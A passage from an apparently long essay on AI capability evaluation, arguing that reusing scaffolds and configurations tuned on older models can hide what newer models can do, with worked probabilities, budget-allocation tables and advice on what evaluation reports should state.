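A scaffold can make a behaviour impossible, whatever the prompt or token budget. For instance, in the earlier example, letting Opus 4.6 filter its tools' results raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%. The lower score is only 2.3 points above Sonnet 4.5's plateau, so an evaluator who kept the old scaffold might have concluded that web research had barely improved in two releases, even though the same model could reach 84% with compaction. (The tests may have differed in other ways, so the three scores aren't strictly comparable.) Letting Opus 4.6 start other agents to handle parts of the work also raised the score by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs, a gain that a scaffold built for one agent could not show.

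Something similar happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran Opus 4.5 in its existing scaffold, CORE-Agent, and released the results. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that a scaffold using Claude Code did far better. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts how the team spent three days checking and then declared the benchmark solved. Some apparent failures were grading errors, which the team corrected by hand.

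The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% on the benchmark's hard version with that scaffold, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 at 62.2%, Sonnet 4 at 46.7% and Opus 4.1 at 42.2%. So the scaffold alone didn't solve the benchmark, and a team that had tried the scaffold only with Opus 4.1 would not have known how well Opus 4.5 could do with it.

METR found no significant difference between its own scaffold and Claude Code when both ran Opus 4.5. An old scaffold can evidently be good enough for one set of tasks and still hide much of what a model can do on another.

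The logs sometimes show whether a limit or the model ended a run. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested two scaffolds on engineering software. With OpenHands, 83 of 510 runs hit a token or time limit, compared with nine of 510 with the other, simpler scaffold. A failure at a limit is weak evidence about the model's ability. But a scaffold can also hide ability when few runs hit a limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. It looks as if the model had no other approach to try, but a different scaffold might have prompted one.

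### Stopping at the old best score

An evaluator who knows the previous best score may be tempted to stop once a new model beats it. Suppose the best score on BrowseComp so far is Opus 4.5's 68%, and the third configuration tested on Opus 4.6 scores 70%. The evaluator could easily stop there, with most of the budget unspent, and report a small improvement when the model can reach 84%.

The warm start would also look very efficient, because under Stoll and colleagues' measure of speedup, a search succeeds once it reaches its target score. Matching an old score is enough for a company checking that an update hasn't broken its product, but not for finding the most a model can do, because the old score was only a lower bound on what the old model could do.

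A match at one token budget is also weak evidence of a match at other budgets. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that models' scores rise at different rates as the budget grows, so their rankings reverse. Two models that tie at 2.5 million tokens could score very differently at 50 million, but the search would have stopped too early to show it.

Evaluators may also miss new capabilities if they think they have finished with a model and search again only when the model's name changes. AISI had already published results for Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model). The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can change its estimates noticeably.

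### How the error builds up over releases

Each search supplies data for the next, so an option that drops out early tends to stay out. Suppose an evaluator starts with the 480 configurations from the earlier example and carries the best half over to each new release. After five releases, 15 are left, and 240 of the dropped configurations have been tested only on the original model, which is now five generations old. If each release has a 10% chance of making one of the dropped configurations much better than any that remain, the chance of this happening at least once in five releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

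General progress can make the abandoned options look even worse. Suppose an evaluator tested a small and a large compaction budget on the first model, and both scored 43%. Later models used only the small budget and scored 50% and 57%. The small budget now averages 50%, while the large one is still at 43%. Comparing these averages makes the large budget look 7 points worse, even though the two budgets tied on the only model tested with both. A surrogate that records which model produced each score avoids this mistake, but it still has only one old result for the large budget.

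The evaluator would also become more confident, because each release adds more skewed evidence. Retesting mostly old favourites can make successive models look more alike than they are.

Some bias arises even when nothing changes between models. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that when a search tests promising options more often, each option's recorded average tends to be below its true value. The search retests an option that scores too high at first, which brings its average back towards the true value, but it drops an option that scores too low, so that error is never corrected.

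Their simplest case has two options. The search tests each one once, then gives a third test to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. If each test has a 50% chance of success, each option's recorded success rate will average 43.75%, which is 6.25 points too low. The earlier warning that the best of many noisy scores is usually too high still holds, because it applies to whichever option happens to win, whereas this underestimate applies to an option chosen in advance.

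The proof requires that results from one option never affect the choice among the others (except when there are only two options). Bayesian optimization usually breaks this condition, because a result for one configuration changes the predictions for similar ones. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* covers more cases. It shows that the bias remains when a learner tests poor-looking options less often instead of avoiding them, and that most Bayesian learners also underestimate an option's value.

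Nie and colleagues assume that an option's true value stays the same, so only bad luck can mislead the search. Evaluators also face a more serious problem, because when a new model can use an option better than earlier models could, even a perfectly accurate old score is too low.

The same pattern occurs outside machine learning. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect and showed that organizations that repeat what worked become biased against risky and novel alternatives. Adapting more slowly or remembering less reliably reduces the bias, much as Bogunovic and colleagues' gradual forgetting does. But Denrell and March point out that it also means persisting longer with options that really are bad.

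*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) studies software that decides where to send police. Officers record crimes where the software sends them, and those records are fed back into the software, so it keeps sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken this loop but don't remove it. For evaluators, the nearest equivalent is a report from an outsider like Carlini of a success that their own search missed. Such reports help, but evaluators would rather not wait for them when a capability is dangerous.

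No study seems to have followed a search through several releases of a language model and measured how far it fell behind searches started from scratch on each release. The argument that the error builds up is based on these related results and on arithmetic, so the size of the error in practice is unknown.

### When old results are a fair guide

None of this would matter much if new models were mostly better at what old models already did. There is some evidence for that view. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, examined whether progress has shifted towards harder tasks. They compared METR's time-horizon data with a very simple model, in which each AI model has one ability θ, each task has one difficulty b, and

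log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

where p is the chance of success. Suppose an early AI model solves an easy task 50% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. If ability rises by 2, the success rates become 88% and 7%. If it rises by 2 again, they become 98% and 36%. The second improvement adds 10 points on the easy task and 29 on the hard one, which looks like a new talent for hard tasks. But the easy task simply had little room left to improve.

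Meng and colleagues found that this explained most of the apparent shift. To look for anything more, they used LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems that models answer without a scaffold. They avoided agent benchmarks here because new models nearly always come with new scaffolds, which makes it impossible to tell which one caused a gain. Models released after September 2024 did show a modest new improvement. They solved about 25% of the hardest problems, instead of the 18% their other scores predicted.

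The result is about tasks rather than configurations. Even for tasks, a single rising ability is less reassuring than it may seem. In the example, the success rate on the hard task rose from 1% to 36% without any change in the pattern of progress. An evaluator who made five attempts when the rate was 1% would have a 95% chance of seeing no successes, and might drop the task.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* also found more cases of improvement where the model already had some success. Compared with a single answer from the same model, the simpler scaffold made success more reliable in 31 of 102 combinations of model and task, and produced a first success in ten. OpenHands made success more reliable in 22 and produced a first success in nine. But these results come from adding a scaffold to a model, so they may not be a good guide to what happens when a new model replaces an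 old one.

McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations and found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks in that analysis. On three of the six, the gains were significantly concentrated on harder tasks. Newer models were also more reliable on tasks within their reach on five of the six.

AISI also found cases where the old limits were fine. Raising the token budget beyond the highest level in common use added only about 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both software benchmarks, and 0.3 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The same kind of increase added about 12 points each on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

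*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. An evaluator could conclude that the old limit needs raising, without assuming that the new model will gain more from each extra token.

Short tests can at least show that a model has changed. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations apart with 20 runs of at most a million tokens each. The full evaluation had five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, so the short version's token limit was less than a thousandth of the full evaluation's. However, they found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from older models. An evaluator can therefore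 use a short test to decide when to search again, but not to predict what the search will find.

### When a newer model does worse

A warm start can also mislead evaluators who assume that every ability improves. AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. An evaluator who skips tasks the last model solved to save money would count some of the new model's failures as successes. The overall score would be too high, and the evaluator might stop searching before finding a configuration that restores the lost ability.

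*AutoLab* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer models on long research and engineering tasks, all in the same scaffold. Three of the newer models did modestly better overall. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.09 lower on average than Qwen 3.5 Plus. It still did well at developing machine-learning models, but it scored at or near zero in three other categories, including GPU programming. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved the most overall but did worse than its predecessor at GPU programming.

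If a model that does well elsewhere scores near zero, it may have lost some ability, or it may no longer work well with the scaffold, as when newer Claude models added invented fields to Pi's editing requests. The evaluator can't tell which from the average score, and so has to read the failed runs.

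## Dividing the budget between inherited and fresh search

An evaluator can split a fixed budget between configurations chosen using earlier results and configurations chosen without them. The right split depends on how much work the earlier results save and how much harm missing a capability would do.

### What a warm start saves

The speedups reported so far are mostly measured in test runs. A warm start can also save engineers' time and calendar days, which may matter more to an evaluator close to a release date.

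Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of METR's time-horizon paper, that METR spent around two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of two models, one of them the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper covers 13 models, and METR reused the same scaffolding for the rest with at most minor changes. Giving ten more models the same attention would have taken another 20 to 30 engineer-weeks. At the $143.61 an hour the paper assumes for a human expert, that is roughly $11,500 to $17,200 per model. METR accepted some uncertainty in return for this saving. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound and say that some models may be somewhat more capable than the scores suggest.

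An inherited scaffold can also run on the day the evaluator gets access to a new model, while a new scaffold that takes three weeks to develop may not be ready before the release. The evaluator can start some of the fresh work before getting access, though, because writing new prompts, building a plain scaffold and listing random configurations don't require the model.

Whether the cost of the old search should count depends on why the evaluator ran it. Suppose a cold start takes c tests per release, a warm start takes w, and the original search took F. The warm starts have paid for the original search after

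F / (c − w)

releases. Suppose the warm start saves 15 of 40 tests, as in the earlier example based on Stoll and colleagues' results. If the evaluator ran an original search of 40 tests only to have data to reuse, it pays for itself at the third release. If the evaluator needed that search anyway to assess the old model, its cost is already spent and the saving begins at once. But collecting 1,800 runs to train a learned prior, as in the earlier example, would take 120 releases to pay back at 15 tests each. A report can reasonably leave out the cost of the old search, provided it says so.

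The budget for a warm start should include repairs. An engineer who spends a week finding out why a new model's edits keep failing in an old tool has used up a good part of the two or three weeks the warm start saved.

### Measuring the saving fairly

To measure what reuse saves, an evaluator has to run a cold start with the same total budget. That budget should include the tokens used by the model under test and by any model that rewrites the prompts or the scaffold.

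Both searches also need repeating with different random seeds. In the VERSE experiments on tuned scaffolds, the final scores of repeated searches with the same method differed by up to 4.3 points. If the final scores of repeated searches have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with n searches of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 3√(2/n). A 2-point advantage would equal two standard errors with 18 searches of each kind. Evaluators won't run 36 searches on every release, but researchers could run that many with cheap models. Evaluators could instead run one search of each kind per release and pool the differences over several years.

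Even a fair win over a cold start doesn't show that the scaffold was worth having. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scaffold search with making more attempts. Three models ran on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a budget of five rounds of search or five attempts. A single attempt with the starting scaffold solved 68.2% of the tasks on average. When the model made five attempts and picked the one it judged best, the figure rose to 72.3%. After five rounds of scaffold search without access to the tasks' tests, it was 67.4%.

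They also ran the scaffold search on 45 tasks, with the tests available, and tried the result on 34 others, where the starting and tuned scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. Scaffold changes did help on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. Letting an agent revise its own scaffold during a game, rather than only its approach, raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The value of a tuned scaffold therefore depends heavily on the tasks, and an evaluator can't assume that one tuned on command-line work will help on less familiar tasks.

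Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a tuned scaffold's gain into three parts:

- Extra compute: the gain from giving the original scaffold as much compute per task as the tuned one uses, for example by making several attempts.
- Overfitting: the points the tuned scaffold loses when someone removes the tricks that work only on that benchmark.
- Remainder: whatever is left, which is the most that could be a general improvement.

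In one test, tuning raised a small Qwen model's score on a software benchmark by 27.1 points. About 6 points came from extra compute and 6 from overfitting, which left about 15. Across the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. An AI agent looked for overfitting and a person reviewed its findings, so some overfitting probably escaped notice and its share could be higher.

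In the most extreme example, on a simulation of household chores called ALFWorld, the search produced a 503-line scaffold that solved every practice task without calling the language model. It relied on a table of where objects are usually kept and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. An evaluator who inherited that scaffold would record the same score for every later model, however capable. Testing on new ALFWorld tasks didn't expose the problem, because those tasks followed the same patterns. Counting the model's calls, or running the scaffold with a much weaker model, would expose it.

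### How many tests to reserve for fresh search

Suppose a new capability appears in 5% of all configurations, but the old results make that region look poor, so the inherited search gives it only 0.2% of its tests. The evaluator can afford 100 tests and reserves k of them for configurations drawn uniformly at random. If every test is independent, the chance of finding the capability is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

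where p is the region's share of the space and q is its share of the inherited tests. A pure cold start has k = 100 and finds the capability with a probability of 99.4%. A pure warm start has k = 0 and finds it with a probability of 18.1%.

These figures assume that a single test in the region will detect the capability, which is often too optimistic. For instance, if a model with the right configuration completes a simulated attack in 10% of attempts, an evaluator who makes five attempts per configuration has only a 41% chance of seeing at least one success. The table includes a case where each test in the region has a 50% chance of detecting the capability. It also includes a region a tenth of the size, with the inherited search's share of tests there cut to 0.02% to match.

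| Division of 100 tests | 5% region, one test is enough | 5% region, each test detects it half the time | 0.5% region, one test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inherited | 18.1% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 20 uniform, 80 inherited | 69.5% | 44.4% | 11.0% |
| 50 uniform, 50 inherited | 93.0% | 73.2% | 22.9% |
| All uniform | 99.4% | 92.0% | 39.4% |

When the region covers 5% of the space, the first 20 uniform tests provide most of the benefit. They also slow the inherited search fairly little, since with 80 tests instead of 100, it needs a total budget at most 1.25 times as large to get equally far.

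When the region covers 0.5% of the space, no division of 100 tests works well. A 95% chance of reaching the region requires 598 uniform tests, compared with 59 for the larger region. At ten tests a week, that takes more than a year instead of six weeks.

Better information helps more than a larger reserve here. If the developer's staff can say which settings changed in training, the evaluator can aim the fresh tests at them. Raising the region's share of the fresh tests from 0.5% to 5% gives roughly the same chance as the larger region in the table. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on emerging practice from an association of AI developers, lists working closely with post-training teams as a good practice.

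The calculation only covers configurations that are on the list, so the evaluator should add any new options before drawing the random configurations.

Trials in a real search also aren't independent. Bayesian optimization tests configurations similar to those that succeeded, so it may confirm a discovery quickly after one lucky success, but it may also avoid a promising region after one unlucky failure.

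Each random test is useful on its own, but an automatic optimizer needs a minimum budget to accomplish anything. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided a scaffold's text into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, its format rules and its rules for checking and correcting itself. They gave a prompt optimizer 64 practice runs, 16 to improve each part. The optimizer has to score the old and new text, then score any accepted change again on a larger set. Sixteen runs were too few for this, so all four parts stayed empty.

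With 32 runs spent on the self-correction rules alone, a small model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 64.2% to 76.1%. In a separate test with 64 runs, it rose to 72.4%, which was not a statistically significant gain. On a simulated shopping site, concentrating the budget brought no gain.

An evaluator who reserves a fifth of the budget for a fresh automatic search should check that this is enough for the optimizer to accept at least one change. Nguyen and colleagues recommend finding out which part matters and concentrating on it. This makes sense for one model, but carrying the answer over to the next is risky, because the new model may no longer make the mistakes that self-correction rules helped with.

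### Why the right share depends on the purpose

Evaluators measuring how fast models are improving have a good reason to keep the scaffold fixed, so that only the model changes. But finding the most a new model can do requires changing whatever limits its performance.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way. How strictly to standardize the prompts and settings that produce those answers depends on the goal, because a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Evaluations of agents are outside the document's formal scope, though the network says many of the practices apply to them too.

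A fixed scaffold doesn't make a comparison entirely fair. Suppose an old model scores 40% with it and could reach 45% with the best scaffold, while a new model scores 50% and could reach 70%. The score with the fixed scaffold improves by 10 points, but the highest achievable score rises by 25. An evaluator who wants to measure both should run the fixed scaffold a few times for the trend, search separately for the highest score, and report the two results under different names.

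The split also depends on how serious a miss would be. The Frontier Model Forum notes that missing a potentially harmful capability has greater consequences than running extra tests, so developers may choose to over-include models for further assessment. For a rough estimate using the earlier example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a release has a hidden capability in the 5% region, and that the evaluator loses the value of one test for each test moved from the inherited search to the fresh one. The table shows how many of the 100 tests are worth reserving for the fresh search.

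| Cost of missing the capability, measured in tests | Tests worth reserving |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 75 |

A company checking that an update hasn't broken its product may be in the first row. An evaluator testing whether a model can attack corporate networks could easily be in the third. Both the 10% and the loss from a miss are guesses, but they can be wrong by a fair amount without changing the general answer. For example, a 5% chance and a loss of 2,000 tests also give 28.

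### What each safeguard fails to catch

Reserving part of the budget for fresh search protects against old results wrongly ruling out regions of the search space, if those regions are large enough for the fresh tests to hit. At least some of the fresh tests should use newly written prompts and scaffolds, because a random choice among old ones is still partly inherited.

When a prior fades with each test, as in πBO, the search can move away from the options that earlier searches favoured, even if nobody notices a problem. This protection is weaker when the search is short or when the surrogate also includes the old scores.

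An evaluator can also run the inherited and fresh searches side by side and compare them midway. This can show that the old results are misleading, but it is a poor reason to abandon the fresh search. Suppose the evaluator reserves 20 uniform tests but moves the last ten to the inherited search if the first ten find nothing. Ten tests miss a 5% region 60% of the time, and moving the rest lowers the overall chance of finding the capability from 69.5% to 50.0%. The evaluator should therefore use the comparison only to increase the fresh share, not to reduce it. The comparison should also use an equal number of tests from each search, so that neither has more chances of a lucky score.

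Retesting settings that once made no difference would have shown that the compaction budget, which didn't matter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, mattered a great deal for later models. The evaluator takes the best configuration so far and changes one such setting at a time, preferably to an extreme value, because noise can hide the effect of a small change. Ten settings take ten tests. This method misses settings that help only in combination, such as a longer history that is useful only if the model is also prompted to keep notes. With one run of 89 tasks per change, it will also miss most gains of less than about 14 points, or two standard errors.

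The plain scaffold recommended earlier serves as a control for the inherited scaffold, as long as both have the same token budget. The plain scaffold may need to spend its share on several attempts.

But the plain scaffold can fail along with the inherited one. In one of the games that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0 in OpenAI's Codex and 11.8 in a scaffold designed for such games. It scored 100 when it could also write its own tools and revise the rest of the scaffold. An evaluator who had compared only the first two setups might have concluded that the model was bad at the game. Letting a new model modify its scaffold is therefore a useful kind of fresh search, although it made no difference in some of the other games.

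These safeguards cover different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. One way to divide 100 tests would be:

| Tests | Use |
|---|---|
| 5 | Repeat the old best configuration |
| 5 | Repeat the plain scaffold with the same token budget |
| 30 | Try random configurations from an updated list |
| 10 | Change one supposedly unimportant setting at a time |
| 40 | Search with the help of old results |
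| 10 | Rerun the best few configurations on tasks the search never used |

If the capability is in a 5% region and one test there is enough to detect it, this plan has about an 80% chance of finding it, even if only the random and inherited tests can reach the region. Nobody has tested this division on successive language models. An evaluator with a larger budget could reserve much more for random tests.

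### Guidance that an agent interprets

Another safeguard is to give the new model old lessons as written advice rather than as code. A scaffold written as code applies its rules whether or not a model needs them, as with the context resets that Anthropic removed for Claude Opus 4.5. A person could ignore advice that didn't fit, and an AI agent may be able to too.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, tested a version of this idea:

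1. Tune a scaffold on practice tasks in the usual way.
2. Rewrite its tools, rules and notes as guidance for a reviewer, which is another AI agent and may run on the same model.
3. Run the main agent in a plain scaffold with a single command-line tool.
4. Before each action, let the reviewer read the proposal and either pass it unchanged or make the smallest correction that the guidance calls for.
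5. Carry out the approved action in the plain scaffold and show the main agent the result, but not the reviewer's notes.

The comparison of the two forms used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on spreadsheet work, tasks in simulated apps and a chemistry problem. The plain scaffold averaged 68.6%, the tuned code 78.1% and the reviewer with guidance 81.1%. A reviewer without the guidance reached 69.2%, so adding a reviewer explains little of the gain by itself.

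The reviewer's 3-point advantage over code is uneven. Half of it comes from one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on spreadsheets, where the reviewer scored 86% and the code 77%. With the same model on the simulated apps, code did slightly better, at 91.1% compared with 89.3%, a difference of one out of 56 test scenarios.

The reviewer is useful to an evaluator because it can leave a good action alone even if an old rule would have blocked it. However, Ye and colleagues compared two forms of the same guidance, so their result doesn't show how well guidance from an old model works for a new one. A reviewer that relies too heavily on its notes could "correct" an unfamiliar approach that would have worked. The reviewer also uses extra tokens, and if it runs on a stronger model than the one under test, the score no longer measures what the weaker model can do. A sensible check is to count how often the reviewer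 intervenes and run some of the same tasks without it.

*Harness-Zero* mainly aimed to train a model on the corrected actions so that it would no longer need the tuned scaffold. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 44.3% of the tasks in the plain scaffold, up from 23.3%. Before this training, it had solved 41.7% in the tuned scaffold. If developers train new releases similarly, some rules in an evaluator's old scaffold may duplicate what the model has already learned.

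### Judging a new model by comparison with an old one

Developers sometimes replace a full search on a new model with a relative capability assessment. They infer the new model's risk by comparing its scores with those of a model they have already evaluated. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways a new model can pass. It can be less capable than a model the developer judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe, if the new model will have similar safeguards.

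Reusing earlier search results saves a lot of work, and the forum says it is usually enough for models behind the frontier. The forum also recommends using prompting techniques consistently across the models being compared. This prevents a developer from giving one model an easier test but can cause a problem when the shared configuration comes from the older model.

A new model's score in a configuration tuned for an old model is only a lower bound on what the new model can do. Suppose the old model scores 50% in that configuration and the new model scores 45%. The new model might reach 65% with a fresh search, so the developer can't conclude that it is less capable and therefore safe enough. That conclusion requires an upper bound for the new model, which an inherited configuration can't provide. Giving both models the same amount of elicitation effort would be fairer than giving them the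 same configuration, but it would take more resources.

The forum recognizes part of this problem. It says that a model with a qualitatively new capability, such as computer use or extended reasoning, may need a separate assessment even if it looks weaker on standard benchmarks, and that experts should then judge whether the capability changes the risk. The forum gives longer context as an example of something that might not need extra tests if it doesn't expand what an adversary could achieve. AISI's results with larger token budgets are a reason for caution about that example, since models that can keep working through very long records have completed attacks that no model completed with smaller budgets.

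The forum also says that when a new model is only an incremental improvement, developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation. It recommends more experiments for larger jumps. But a developer may need those experiments to find out how large the jump is. For example, someone who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much Claude Opus 4.6 would gain from a larger compaction budget would have predicted no gain.

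Many developers also decide in advance what will trigger a fuller assessment, such as a certain rise in performance or amount of time. A time limit protects better against the errors that inherited configurations can cause, because it doesn't depend on scores that those configurations may have lowered. A performance trigger works best if the developer compares each new model with the last one that had a full search. If the developer compares each release only with the one before, performance can rise by 15 points over five releases without triggering a fuller assessment, because each rise of 3 points is too small.

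### What a report should say about inherited configurations

AISI's elicitation checklist is a good starting point for evaluators. It includes establishing a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of the search. AISI also asks its researchers to report negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. This saves effort within one model release, but a negative result can mislead people at the next. A note that a larger token budget made no difference should therefore name the model, the date and the range of budgets tested.

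The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. It suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, then, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. On an 89-task benchmark, the final set would have 18 to 27 tasks. If the model solves 40% of them, the standard error would be about 9 to 12 percentage points, so a larger benchmark would be much better.

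When configurations are inherited, the tasks used for tuning and the final set have to stay separate for years. If an evaluator tuned last year's scaffold on tasks that are in this year's final set, the scaffold is already fitted to them, even if nobody looks at those tasks this year. The simplest solution is to keep the same final set untouched across releases or to write new tasks for it.

Beyond this general advice, a reader needs a few facts about inheritance to judge how much a low score means:

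- Origin: which model each prompt, tool and scaffold was first made for, and what has changed since.
- Exclusions: which options the evaluator left out, and the last model tested with each of them.
- Fresh tests: how many tests used configurations chosen without old results, and the best score among them.
- Controls: how the plain scaffold scored with the same token budget, and whether there was a cold-start comparison.
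- Limits: how many runs ended at a token or time limit, and whether scores were still rising there.
- Cost: the total number of runs, tokens and engineer-weeks, and whether this includes the old search.

An evaluator can report most of this in a short paragraph, stating, for example, that the scaffold dates from the previous release, that 20 of the 100 tests used random configurations, and that no test used more than 10 million tokens. A reader could then see that the tests might have missed an ability that needs 30 million tokens, and could ask for a test with that many before relying on the result.
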